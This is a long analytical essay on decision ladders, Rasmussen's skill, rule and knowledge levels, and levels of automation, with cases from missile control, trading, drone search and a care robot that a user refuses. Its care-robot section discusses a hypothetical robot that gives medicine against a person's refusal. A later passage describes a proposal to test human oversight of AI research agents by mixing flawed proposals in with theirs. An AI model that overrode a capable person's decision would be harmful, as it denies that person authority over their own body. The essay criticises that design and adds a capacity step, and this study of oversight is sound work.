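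Townsend and colleagues give two examples from cars, and neither fits the 1983 criteria well. Their skill-level example is the brake light, which comes on when the driver presses the pedal. They call this a feedback mechanism, but the circuit only closes a switch to light a lamp. It doesn't measure or correct anything, and the skill involved is the driver's. The pedal press is a discrete trigger for a fixed response, so it resembles a sign more than a signal. But the brake light doesn't fit the rule-based level well either, because the switch doesn't recognise a situation.

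Their rule-level example is adaptive cruise control, which monitors the vehicles ahead and adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance. Keeping that distance is skill-based, even though it can be stated as a rule, because the system continuously tracks a gap and corrects deviations from it, just as the operator in Rasmussen's example keeps a needle on a mark. The system's behaviour is rule-based when it changes mode, for instance when it returns to a set speed because the car ahead has left the lane.

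Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that people and machines work through different mechanisms, and say that only the outputs are comparable. But the output alone doesn't show which level produced it. An operator may turn the same valve while tracking a needle, as a drilled response, or after reasoning that a pipe is leaking. The difference shows only when circumstances change and the usual movement is no longer right.

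### Ability and authority at the top of the ladder

Townsend and colleagues write that autonomous agents "currently cannot undertake knowledge-based processing", which they say would require understanding the wider context and the alternatives, and predicting future actions. In the care robot's case, they find knowledge-based processing only in experienced people such as medical professionals and carers. Their claim about agents is hard to reconcile with the scheme they take from Sheridan, which associates deep learning with the knowledge level.

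It is also out of date as a general statement about machines. In May 2026, *The Decoder* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* how its model, working with one researcher for 60 hours, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although the scheme had survived two years of expert review. Both tasks meet Rasmussen's main conditions because the goal was explicit, no known procedure led to it, and the only way to judge an approach was to work out where it would lead.

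A step is rule-based only if a rule for the situation already exists, and none exists for an 80-year-old open problem. These models may be partly applying patterns stored from the many proofs and programs they have absorbed, but that doesn't make the work rule-based, because Rasmussen included analogy and ready-made solutions among the means people use in knowledge-based reasoning.

A better reason for caution is that results in mathematics and cryptography are unusually easy to check: other mathematicians can verify a proof, and an attack on a signature scheme either works or fails. A robot that misjudges why someone is refusing tablets may never receive any sign of its error. The 2026 results therefore show that some machines can reason at this level, but not that any particular care robot does it well. A designer may still withhold a step from a machine that performs it badly, but needs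 evidence about that machine and that step, and must reassess the decision whenever the software changes.

The case for human judgement at the top of the ladder should therefore rest on standing and accountability rather than predictive skill. Even a robot that could predict the consequences of a missed dose better than any nurse would have no standing to decide that a person's safety outweighs that person's refusal. A surgeon with a perfect record also needs the patient's consent, because it is the patient's body. Somebody also has to answer for the outcome. A nurse can lose a licence, a care provider can be sued, and relatives can demand an explanation from someone who had the power to decide otherwise.

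Townsend and colleagues make part of this argument. They say vehicles lack knowledge-based processing largely because of ethical, moral and legal issues, which are reasons not to permit a machine to act, however capable it is. They also specify that stakeholders, the people whose knowledge or interests should shape the decision, make the moral choice and the robot only carries it out.

The two justifications have different consequences for a map. A more capable model makes human ranking of the goals unnecessary if people do it only because the machine can't, but changes nothing at that step if they do it because they have the authority, although the model might take over predicting the consequences. Authority therefore applies to particular steps, above all evaluating options against goals, and doesn't automatically cover the whole top band. The argument from authority requires that people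 can really choose, not that they choose better than a machine. In *From Tool to Agent*, workers could remain accountable after the authority to decide had shifted to the system, and a map with a person's name at the top of the ladder may hide that arrangement.

### A test for one step

Analysts of workplace accidents have had a similar problem with classification. *An algorithm for classifying error types of front-line workers* notes that the literature offers many error categories but little guidance on how to assign events to them. It presents a procedure based on SRK and reports a test on 36 accidents at a heavy machinery manufacturer, followed by a test of an improved version on 20 accidents and 14 near misses at an oil distribution company. Knowledge-based errors made up 11% of the results in the first study and none in the second, while "no worker error" rose from 30% to 78.1%. The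 companies, the events and the procedure all differed, so the cause of the change is unclear. But the large "no worker error" category is a useful precedent, because with it analysts don't have to force every event into a level. A mapper needs a similar category for things like brake-light switches.

The following questions turn Rasmussen's criteria into a test. The mapper asks them about one step, one performer and one kind of situation.

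| Question | Change to try | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response continuously follow a changing quantity? | Alter the quantity slightly and see whether the response shifts with it | Skill-based |
| Does a recognised condition call up a response that already existed? | Keep the cue but change what caused it, and see whether the response stays the same | Rule-based |
| Does the performer compare possible responses with an explicit goal, by trying them or predicting their effects? | Change the goal or block the usual response, and see whether a suitable new one appears without a new rule or more training | Knowledge-based |

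If every answer is no, the mapper leaves the step without a level. If more than one answer is yes, the step may be too large and need splitting, or the performer may switch levels as circumstances change. If the performer does switch, the mapper records both levels and the trigger.

The changes are especially important for machines, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action. Rasmussen made a related point about models of human performance. A well-adapted person's behaviour mostly reflects the surroundings, so researchers learn little about the process behind it from successes and more from cases where performance breaks down.

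Errors in existing logs are a second source of evidence. Johnson lists typical errors for each level. Skill-based errors come from the ordinary variability of performance, such as braking slightly late. Rule-based errors include misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule and misremembering the right one. Knowledge-based errors come from incomplete or incorrect knowledge, or from workload and outside constraints.

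When a lorry ahead slows down, a cruise control system with a fixed controller brakes to keep its distance. The faster the gap shrinks, the harder the car brakes. It responds the same way if the lorry is slowing because the road ahead is flooded, and it doesn't brake more gently for a passenger with a hurt back until somebody adjusts a setting. This step is skill-based, but it is a very basic form of skill because a simple controller like this corrects errors without anticipating them.

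**A learned driving policy.** Suppose engineers have trained a neural network on recorded driving to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. It adjusts smoothly to the road and slows before a bend, the kind of anticipation Rasmussen considered typical of skill. Its response to a red traffic light is rule-based, although nobody wrote the rule and the network can't report it. Whether the rule can be reported is a helpful criterion for classifying people's behaviour, but the mapper has to drop it here.

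Next, suppose the light is stuck on red and a police officer is waving cars through. If the car goes, the network may have learned this from recordings of police officers. The mapper therefore needs a case that the training data is unlikely to contain, such as a resident waving a bedsheet in front of a collapsed bridge. Even then, the car may stop only because there is a person in the road. Changing the goal is a better test. If the network cannot take in a new goal, such as avoiding sudden movements for an injured passenger, it fails the third question. If another driving system simulates several manoeuvres and scores them against a goal, the mapper should enter that comparison as a separate, knowledge-based step and note which situations the simulation covers.

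Suppose a language-model agent has to get someone to a hospital appointment after their car breaks down. Its instructions say to book a taxi if the car is unavailable, so booking one is rule-based. Skill hardly comes into it, because the agent works with text and has no continuous quantity to track. Then the taxi drivers go on strike. An agent that keeps trying one taxi company after another is behaving like the operators who searched for a procedure that nobody had written. An agent that compares the train, a lift from a neighbour and a later appointment has moved to the knowledge level. If it then learns that the passenger can't sit upright, it should rule out the train without needing a rule about trains. The mapper would enter this step as rule-based when taxis are running and knowledge-based when they aren't. The mapper also has to settle separately whether the agent has the authority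 to move the appointment without asking the patient.

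## Dividing the steps between people and the machine

The ladder and the SRK levels don't specify who should perform each step, so an analyst also marks each step with a level of automation, a position on a scale from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. For the steps the machine performs, the analyst then asks which of the resulting states of knowledge the person will still need.

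Suppose the overheating car drives itself and asks its passenger to approve leaving the motorway at the next exit. The passenger hasn't seen the temperature gauge, doesn't know that stopping on the hard shoulder was an option, and can't tell whether the software ranked safety above punctuality. The passenger can press "yes" but has little to base the answer on.

### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale of automation levels in 1978. In the early 2000s, Cummings and Guerlain applied a later version to a decision ladder in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

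| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
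| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

If a distracted person does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, although the two levels look similar.

Newer scales describe the person's part instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still have a user who approves everything. On either scale, one level for a whole system is too coarse for a decision ladder, so the analyst assigns a level to each step or small group of steps.

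### Finding missiles and choosing between them

Cummings and Guerlain were working on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was designing so that a controller could redirect it in flight. One strike could involve 128 missiles. Some might circle until a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that can be located once it starts transmitting. Nobody had done the controller's job before, so there were no experts to observe.

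The first version of the ladder does not specify who or what performs each step. After the alert about a new target, a person or the machine has to check which missiles are currently assigned to which targets and identify the missiles that could reach the new one. The top of the ladder covers predicting how redirecting each of these missiles would affect the rest of the strike and comparing those effects with the strike's goals. The falling leg covers choosing a missile, preparing the commands and sending them.

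Finding the candidates means checking every missile against fixed requirements, such as enough fuel and the right warhead. This is slow, tedious work for a person and easy for a computer, so Cummings and Guerlain gave it at least level 7. They judged that the controller would lose no state of knowledge that another step needs. That is true only while the computer's data are correct. In their display, an empty cell means that a missile can't reach a target, but the display doesn't show why. If a faulty fuel reading excluded the best missile, the controller would have no cue to look for it.

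Choosing between the candidates is harder to automate because "best" has no fixed meaning. For example, an intelligence agency may have warned that another target will probably appear soon, which is a reason to hold a particular missile back, or another missile may be losing its communications. Cummings and Guerlain did not expect an algorithm to take all such facts into account, so they classed the choice as knowledge-based and ruled out level 6 and above.

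Cummings and Guerlain then drew the possible automation on the ladder as shunts. With full automation, the shunt runs along the bottom of the ladder, and every state of knowledge is inside the computer. If the computer only recommends a missile, the shunt is shorter, but the controller still skips the trade-offs between candidates and the likely outcome of each choice. The controller needs both for the last state of knowledge on the ladder, which is whether the right missile has been selected. At levels 5 and 6, the controller has to approve or veto the choice at that point without having compared the candidates. They expected this to encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

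A controller can lose the same knowledge without any computer. If a superior orders the use of a particular missile, the controller also goes straight to carrying out the choice. But in that case a person made the comparison, or should have, and can explain it.

### The experiment with recommendations

Cummings and Guerlain could not determine from the ladder whether the computer should recommend a missile or only show the candidates, so they tested 64 undergraduates from a University of Virginia course on human-machine interfaces. Six others had failed the qualifying quiz on reading the display. After about an hour and a half of training, each student completed two trials. In each, the student heard a scenario, looked at a map of missiles and targets, and circled an answer on a printed decision matrix while a fellow student timed the decision with a stopwatch.

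The matrix had a row for each missile and a column for each target. The new target's column listed the time left to redirect each candidate missile. In one of the two trials, each candidate also had a circle, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. An algorithm calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling. Half the students received intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its top recommendation wrong. The researchers varied the order of the trials so that practice would not favour either version.

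Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The effect was large (partial eta squared = .374), but Cummings and Guerlain don't report average times. The recommendations didn't significantly affect overall accuracy (p = .222), but students given a wrong recommendation made significantly more errors than students given a right one (p = .024). They didn't take significantly longer, which suggests that the conflicting intelligence made few of them stop and check.

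Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid seemed to induce a bias, but acknowledged that their test did not establish cause and effect. There are two further reasons for caution. First, the students with the wrong recommendation had to deal with an extra fact, so their scenario may have been harder even without the shaded circles. The study doesn't report a comparison with students who were given the same intelligence and no recommendation, which would separate these explanations. Second, the McNemar test they used compares paired answers from the same people, but the right and wrong recommendations went to different people.

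The conclusion is still plausible, because other researchers had found a similar pattern. Cummings and Guerlain recount that Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots computer advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with the aid did better than pilots without it when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the current conditions without advising what to do about them.

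For the next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain chose level 7 for finding candidates and level 1 for choosing between them. They planned to reconsider recommendations after watching people use the prototype. Their experiment tested a design choice that the ladder had suggested, not the ladder itself, because a team without a ladder could have had the same doubt about recommendations and run the same test. To test the ladder, researchers would have to compare designs by teams that used one with designs by teams that didn't.

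The study also shows that level numbers can be an unreliable record. Cummings and Guerlain call the shaded circles level 2, but elsewhere they place a recommendation of the best three missiles at level 4. By the wording of the scale, a list of three is level 3, and a black circle beside one of them comes close to level 4. An analyst should therefore pair each number with a description of what the machine will show or do.

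### A second layer for the machine's share

The ten levels describe decisions and actions, so they are a poor fit for steps such as observing. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises how Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation.

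An analyst can mark these four stages as regions of the ladder, then add a second layer that shades the machine's boxes and leaves the person's plain. The researchers who proposed this method tried it on two kinds of automated trading. In basket trading, a trader buys or sells many financial products together to keep them in fixed proportions. In trend following, an algorithm tracks price averages and buys when they indicate a rise.

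| Stage | Steps on the ladder | Basket trading | Trend following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Activation, observe | The trader downloads market data and a script sorts it | A live feed supplies the data, and the trader may watch |
| Analyse it | Identify | Software | Algorithm |
| Select a decision | Predict consequences, evaluate | The trader | The algorithm applies a preset criterion, which the trader can't change while it runs |
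| Act | Choose tasks, plan procedure, execute | The trader sets the details and software places the orders | Algorithm |

Both systems use the same ladder, so a designer can compare them by looking at the shading. The most useful result came from shading each ladder twice, once for routine trading and once for an unexpected situation. With basket orders, the trader always makes the decisions, and also takes over observing and identifying when an order fails, for instance because too few people are selling. When a trend-following system runs into a market crash, the trader suddenly has to observe the whole market, identify the kind of disturbance and decide how to respond. The trader must also find out whether orders the algorithm has already placed have gone through.

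The trader in the second case gets little practice, because the algorithm handles small fluctuations and leaves only the unusual problems. The trader also has fewer ways to recover, such as adjusting a setting or selling to limit the loss. The designer can therefore use the boxes assigned differently in the two drawings to work out what the screen must show when the trader takes over.

Other analysts draw separate ladders for the person and the machine. This works well for a finished product with a fixed division of work, especially if the operator may have to diagnose a fault in the automation. The layered version is easier to change while the division is still undecided. In the trading ladders, the researchers assigned each box to only one party for simplicity. They also had little direct access to professional traders, because the industry is secretive, so they relied on published descriptions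 and on traders employed at a software company. They left experimental tests of the resulting displays for later.

Generative AI is an extreme case for this kind of drawing because, according to *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), it automates all four stages at once, for people with no training and in any domain. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sell their shares may do nothing on the ladder except ask the question and carry out the answer. Researchers established the classic effects of automation on human performance by studying trained operators in bounded domains. It is an open question whether those effects become stronger, weaker or different when the users are untrained and the domain is unrestricted.

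### Supporting a drone search

A ladder can also suggest what a machine should supply when people still make the decision. Hart, Steane and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*, interviewed five mountain-rescue volunteers from England, Scotland and Wales about a hypothetical case of a person missing in a national park. They wanted to know how software that recognises objects in a drone's images could help the payload operator, who watches the images while a pilot flies the drone.

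Their ladder starts when the payload operator notices a possible sighting. Before anyone diverts a search team, the operator has to check whether the sighting is relevant. The operator uses trees and terrain to estimate its size and movement. The distance from the missing person's last known location can rule a sighting out, for example if an elderly person could not have walked that far. The operator also monitors the drone's battery and which resources are free. The search manager, who directs the search from a control vehicle, then decides what to do. An experienced manager may leap from the system state to the task without comparing options.

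Hart and colleagues identified three shortcuts that software could make possible:

- With automatic detection, an operator could go from the alert directly to a task. The volunteers said they would probably not take a detection at face value.
- If the software showed the object's size, motion, speed and distance travelled beside the detection, the operator could go from information to task.
- A list of available resources, ranked by factors such as battery life, time limits and the type of missing person, could take the search manager from options to procedure.

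They did not recommend a shortcut from the sighting to a fixed procedure, because every missing person is different. The noise of an approaching drone, for example, could frighten a vulnerable person into hiding from the rescuers.

The second recommendation is the safest because it gives the operator the facts needed to question the detection. The ranked list is riskier and closely resembles the shaded circles on the missile matrix. If it leaves out fatigue, it could put a team first that the search manager knows has been on the hill since dawn. The list would be safer if it showed the reasons for each position, or showed the resources without ranking them.

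An independent expert reviewed the ladder, but Hart and colleagues want further validation before anyone relies on it. They built it from what five people said they would do, and nobody has yet tested whether the proposed aids speed up a search or make it more accurate.

### When roles shift during the work

In all these examples, the analyst decides in advance who does what. Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, object that people in fast-changing settings don't keep to a fixed division of work. Field studies of firefighters, surgical teams and aircraft-carrier crews show people moving in and out of each other's roles as events require. They argue that a scale of levels leads designers to consider one person, one machine and one well-defined task, and to treat each task as belonging to either the person or the machine.

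They illustrate this with a hypothetical ambulance control room. A machine assigns the nearest first-aid crew to a broken leg and the nearest crew trained in resuscitation to a heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack and sends both crews there, so that the first-aid crew can help until the other arrives. On another call, the machine plans a route, a dispatcher overhears that a road is blocked and suggests a detour, and the driver gets around the blockage by crossing a golf course. The machine then calculates a new route from there. All three planned part of the journey, so a single level beside "plan procedure" would be wrong for most of it.

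Naikar and colleagues also question the assumptions behind individual levels. Levels 2 to 6 require a person who can judge the machine's proposals, but chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's surprising move was brilliant or mistaken. Levels 7 to 10 require a machine that people can safely leave alone, and AI systems still fail in unexpected ways. In a study of military transport scheduling, machine-generated options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When people could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have alone. Better models will weaken some of these points, but a scheduling program can't account for a change in priorities that nobody has entered.

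The objection applies to the levels more than to the ladder. Naikar and colleagues themselves defend the ladder because it doesn't assign the work to anyone. They want designers to ask who *could* perform each step, and to exclude only those who can't or mustn't do it. Cognitive work analysis has a diagram for this in a later phase, called social organisation and cooperation analysis. For the ambulance route, the machine, the driver and both dispatchers would remain candidates, and the designer would make sure each could see and change the plan.

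Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated this approach for systems that combine people and AI, though designers have used it for human teams on military aircraft. Their field evidence also comes from human teams, whose members watch and overhear each other. A machine may give no sign that it has stopped checking something, and when two parties can both do a step, each may assume the other has done it.

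One compromise is to list the people or machines that could perform a step, the event that transfers it between them, and how each learns of the transfer. This would cover a driver who leaves the planned route, but not a situation that nobody foresaw, where Naikar and colleagues most want flexibility. Even in unforeseen situations, some steps should stay with named people. The care robot, for example, doesn't gain the stakeholders' authority to rank the goals at the top of its ladder just because they are busy.

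### Recent uses

Designers still use levels of automation, but increasingly vary them within one decision. *Designing by Degree* develops three ways of dividing work between a naval crew and an uncrewed surface vessel and evaluates them with experts. In one, the crew delegates tasks at a uniform level, and in another it delegates whole goals. In the third, the level varies between stages of the decision, much as Cummings and Guerlain used different levels for finding and choosing.

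Other recent work is about responsibility. *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes marking decision points, where an agent has a choice of actions, and responsibility points, where agents identify the consequences of their decisions. Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, applied cognitive work analysis to a team of people and AI that maintains roads, and found that introducing the AI creates new work for people. For example, highway engineers might have to confirm the AI's maintenance schedule, or traffic managers might have to take on scheduling, and either change requires more coordination. An analyst who only shades existing boxes will miss this work, because the original ladder has no box for checking the machine.

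A checking step is useful only if the person doing it forms an independent judgement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a way to measure this at companies where AI agents carry out AI research. A company would list the decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run or shutting down an agent. It would then mix deliberately flawed proposals with the agents' real ones and count how many the staff override.

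This would make wrong recommendations, like those in the missile experiment, a routine check on a working system. It would also share the experiment's weakness. If staff approved a flawed proposal, the company couldn't tell whether they had deferred to the agent or the flaw was too hard for anyone to spot. To find out, the company could give the same facts to other reviewers without the agent's proposal and see what they decide.

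## Mapping a choice between conflicting goals: a care robot refused by its user

A care robot tells its user that a dose of medicine is due, and the user refuses it. If the robot accepts the refusal, the user may come to harm, but if it gives the medicine anyway, it overrides the user's decision about their own body. Townsend and colleagues built their 2025 study around this hypothetical case and changed the standard decision ladder to fit it.

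Townsend and colleagues call this situation a normative conflict, a term they take from the philosopher John Horty for cases where two actions both ought to happen but cannot both happen. One action follows from respect for autonomy, meaning a person's right to make their own choices, and the other from the duty to prevent harm. The driver of the overheating car also had to give something up, but being late for an appointment rarely wrongs anyone seriously. The robot has to act against a principle that still applies, so somebody has to be able to justify the choice. Townsend and colleagues follow Bernard Williams in treating such conflicts as a normal part of reconciling human values.

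### From the timer to two falling legs

The ladder starts when a timer alerts the robot that medicine is due. The robot interprets the alert and tells the user. The user then refuses, either by ignoring the robot or by stopping it from giving the medicine. In the next box, "diagnose state" (called "identify" in other versions), the robot compares expected with actual events. It finds either that the user is refusing critical medicine, such as insulin for a person with diabetes, or that they are refusing something like a vitamin tablet, which they can miss for a while without much harm.

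The two options at the top of the ladder are to prioritize preventing harm or the user's autonomy. Each option serves one goal at the expense of the other, so choosing between them requires ranking the goals. Townsend and colleagues therefore add an input from above the ladder, where stakeholders supply the ranking, which depends on how critical the medicine is.

A standard ladder has one falling leg, but this one has two, and only one applies on any occasion. On one leg, preventing harm takes priority. The target state is that the user takes the medicine as soon as possible, and the task is to give it, with backup if necessary. On the other, the user's autonomy takes priority and the robot stands down, though it or someone else can return to the matter some hours later.

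Elix and Naikar would probably have kept a single leg and written an open question on it, such as "Should the person have taken the medicine by now?" That works if a nurse will answer the question on the day. A robot that follows prepared rules needs the answers beforehand, and two legs show a reviewer both answers and the condition that selects between them. But two finished legs look complete. A nurse who reads the open question may reply that the answer depends on why the person is refusing, while the two-leg drawing gives her less reason to bring that up.

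### Four states and four falling legs

The extended ladder adds a defeater, or "unless" clause, to each leg. A refusal of critical medicine needs an immediate response unless it can wait, and the robot does not act on a refusal of non-critical medicine unless the user keeps refusing. These clauses produce four diagnosed states, each with its own falling leg.

| Diagnosed state | Example | Goal that comes first | What the robot does |
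|---|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Insulin or an asthma inhaler | Preventing harm | Gives the medicine at once and calls for support where necessary |
| Critical but not urgent | An antibiotic | Preventing harm | Tries again, and gives the medicine or calls for support within two hours |
| Not critical | A vitamin tablet | Respecting autonomy | Does not give the medicine and lets the user carry on with the day |
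| Not critical but repeatedly refused | A vitamin tablet refused ten times in a row | Respecting autonomy, up to a limit | Counts the refusals and contacts support when they reach the limit |

The robot considers urgency only for critical medicine and repetition only for non-critical medicine. A user who has refused an antibiotic for four days therefore gets the same response as one who refuses it for the first time, although the longer refusal is probably more dangerous. Combining all three yes-or-no questions would give eight legs, and each further question would double the number. The mapper therefore has to work out which combinations call for different actions and merge the rest.

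Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, avoided this branching in a simulation of a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. They rated each medicine's impact from 1 to 3 and combined it with the number of consecutive missed doses, so that the resident's expected wellbeing fell as either number rose. This covers the repeatedly refused antibiotic without an extra leg. But a nurse would have to run the calculation to find out when the robot's behaviour changes, whereas she can check four legs by reading them.

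The last row of the table is also questionable. Ten refusals in a row may mean that something is wrong, but they may also mean that the person does not want vitamins. More consistent refusals are stronger evidence of a settled choice, yet after ten of them the robot stops leaving the user alone.

### Ranking the goals in advance

In the study, the stakeholders decide which goal comes first in each state and write the rules and exceptions. The robot detects the state and follows their ranking. Townsend and colleagues expect the stakeholders' decisions on typical examples to become a general rule or precedent that also covers new situations.

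This arrangement lets the stakeholders think about the conflict without time pressure, record their reasons and answer for them later. They could not meet every time someone refused an inhaler. However, they rank the goals for a type of case, and the person refusing the medicine may differ from that type in a way the stakeholders did not consider.

The choice of stakeholders therefore matters. Townsend and colleagues list health practitioners, carers and patients when they describe the ladder, but in their discussion they name doctors, nurses and carers, not patients. Staff have a reason to want the dose taken because they may be blamed if it is missed, but the patient is the one the robot overrules.

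To make the ranking fairer, Townsend and colleagues ask stakeholders to use a thought experiment that the political philosopher John Rawls published in 1971. People choose the principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what class or status they will have in it, so they can't favour themselves. A nurse ranking the robot's goals would have to consider that she might be the person refusing the insulin. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments by Weidinger and McKee in which people behind such a veil gave more priority to the worst off and appealed to fairness more often when explaining their choices. Fear of ending up worst off probably doesn't account for this.

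The veil can correct for a nurse's interest in a quiet shift, but it doesn't resolve this conflict, because people behind it could still disagree about whether it is worse to become dangerously ill without insulin or to be injected by a machine against one's will. The veil also hides people's own circumstances. That is useful in designing a society, where those circumstances would bias the choice, but a person deciding whether to take a tablet should be able to consider how sick it makes them and how much risk they are willing to accept.

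Townsend and colleagues also warn against adding up the considerations on each side. They rely on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in 1988 that an act's moral status is often not the sum of separate contributions from each factor, because one factor can change how much another matters. Suppose a designer gives the harm from a missed dose 8 points and the user's refusal 5 points, and the robot gives the medicine whenever the harm scores higher. If the user has mistaken the insulin for a flu jab, 5 points may be too many, because the user hasn't refused insulin. If the user knows what it is and what will happen without it, raising the harm to 10 shouldn't settle the matter. Because the user's understanding changes how much the refusal counts, the designer can't account for that understanding by adding a fixed number of points.

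This argument counts against the four-leg ladder too. The ladder doesn't use points, but it always overrides a refusal of urgent critical medicine, whether or not the user understands the refusal. Townsend and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that even preventing harm can't always come first, because the harm may be minor and the infringement of autonomy grave. They propose deliberating with stakeholders about how the factors combine, and documenting the deliberation.

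### The missing question about the person

That deliberation has not taken place, because Townsend and colleagues consulted no stakeholders for these ladders and left the interviews to future work. The rankings on the falling legs are therefore the researchers' own illustrations, although the drawing shows them coming from stakeholders.

They also do not claim that any choice on the map is right or good. They present the ladder as a record of what human decision-makers choose, not what they ought to choose. This is a reasonable answer to a critic who would rank the goals differently, but a weaker one to a critic who finds a relevant fact missing, because even someone who would sometimes overrule a refusal needs to know whether the user understood what they were refusing.

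The four diagnosed states cover only the medicine and the number of refusals, not the person's reasons or ability to decide. Suppose a man with diabetes refuses his mealtime insulin because he feels sick and isn't going to eat. The robot classifies the insulin as critical and urgent, so it follows the first leg and gives it to him. Without the meal, the insulin could lower his blood sugar dangerously. Respecting his refusal would also have prevented harm, but the robot had no step for finding that out.

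A human care worker in England would handle the refusal differently. NICE issues guidance for health and social care there, and its home-care guideline includes the person's right to decline in the basic checks for giving medicine, along with the right person, medicine, route, dose and time. After a refusal, the worker should consider waiting a short while before offering the medicine again, and ask about possible causes such as pain or discomfort. The worker also records the refusal and raises it with the care provider.

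Legal duties also depend on whether the person has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, others must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision alone does not show a lack of it. According to the NHS page *Consent to treatment*, doctors must respect a capable adult's informed refusal even if the person will die as a result. Exceptions include some treatment for severe mental illness. If a person lacks capacity, others may act in that person's best interests, but they may use force only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm, and only in proportion to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. England's care regulator confirmed in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) that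 these duties still apply after the court's June 2026 ruling.

Townsend and colleagues may not have meant that the robot should use force. Their study leaves out the details of the conversation between robot and user, and "administer" could include persuasion. The support the robot calls might be a nurse who would check the person's capacity. But the first leg has no step at which a continued refusal stops the robot from giving the medicine, and an engineer working from the ladder would have no reason to add one.

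Ramanayake and Nallur mapped a similar case more cautiously. Their robot detects that a resident has acknowledged a reminder but hasn't taken the medicine. It can report this to a care worker, log it or remind the resident again, but it can't give the medicine itself. The researchers also asked a care practitioner with over ten years' experience to judge example cases for the robot's knowledge base, and had ethicists assess the robot's behaviour. This is much less than a full consultation, but it shows that even a simulation can include outside judgement.

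The public may also judge force by a robot more harshly than force by a human nurse. Laakasuo and colleagues ran four experiments in which 2,150 participants read about a doctor ordering a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were less accepting when the robot did it, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's autonomy. Reactions to written stories don't settle what is right, but an option's acceptability may depend on who performs it, and a description of each step that leaves out the performer will miss this. Stakeholders should therefore review the options again once the analyst knows that a robot will carry out the task.

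### The ladder with a capacity step

The missing step belongs on the rising leg, before anyone ranks the goals, because its result determines whose ranking counts. An analyst can add it as questions in the information circle:

- Is the person awake and able to respond?
- What reason does the person give for refusing?
- Has someone explained, in a way the person can follow, what the medicine is for and what may happen without it?
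- Is there a specific reason to doubt that the person can make this decision now?
- Has the person refused this treatment in advance, or appointed someone to decide for them?

The system-state question is then "Can this person decide about this dose now?" Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information briefly can be enough. A woman with dementia who understands an explanation of her tablets, refuses them and forgets the conversation by lunchtime may therefore have made a valid decision.

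If the person changes their mind after the explanation, the robot gives the medicine. Otherwise, there are four falling legs again, but they now depend on the person's condition.

| What someone has established | Who decides | What the robot does | If the medicine is critical and urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can decide and still refuses | The person | Does not give the medicine, records the refusal and any reason, and offers it again later | Explains the danger and offers to put the person in touch with a clinician at once |
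| There is a specific reason to doubt that the person can decide | A clinician assesses the person first | Does not give the medicine, and contacts someone who can make the assessment | Calls emergency services if nobody can assess the person in time |
| A clinician has found that the person cannot decide | Someone with legal authority, in the person's best interests | Helps only with what that decision-maker has authorised, and uses no force | Contacts the decision-maker at once, and emergency services if there is no answer |
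| The person does not respond | Emergency staff | Calls for help and does not record a refusal | Does the same |

In the original ladder, the robot gave critical medicine despite the refusal, and urgency determined only how soon. Urgency now determines how quickly the robot has to involve a human. The target state also changes from "the user has taken the medicine" to "the person has made an informed decision about this dose, or someone with the authority to decide for them is dealing with it". The robot can reach this state without the user taking the medicine.

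In the third row, the decision-maker might be an attorney the person appointed earlier, or the health professionals treating the person. A valid advance refusal of the treatment may already have settled the question. The row excludes force by the robot because the legal test depends on whether the person using force reasonably believes it is necessary and proportionate, and a robot following a prepared leg has not made that judgement.

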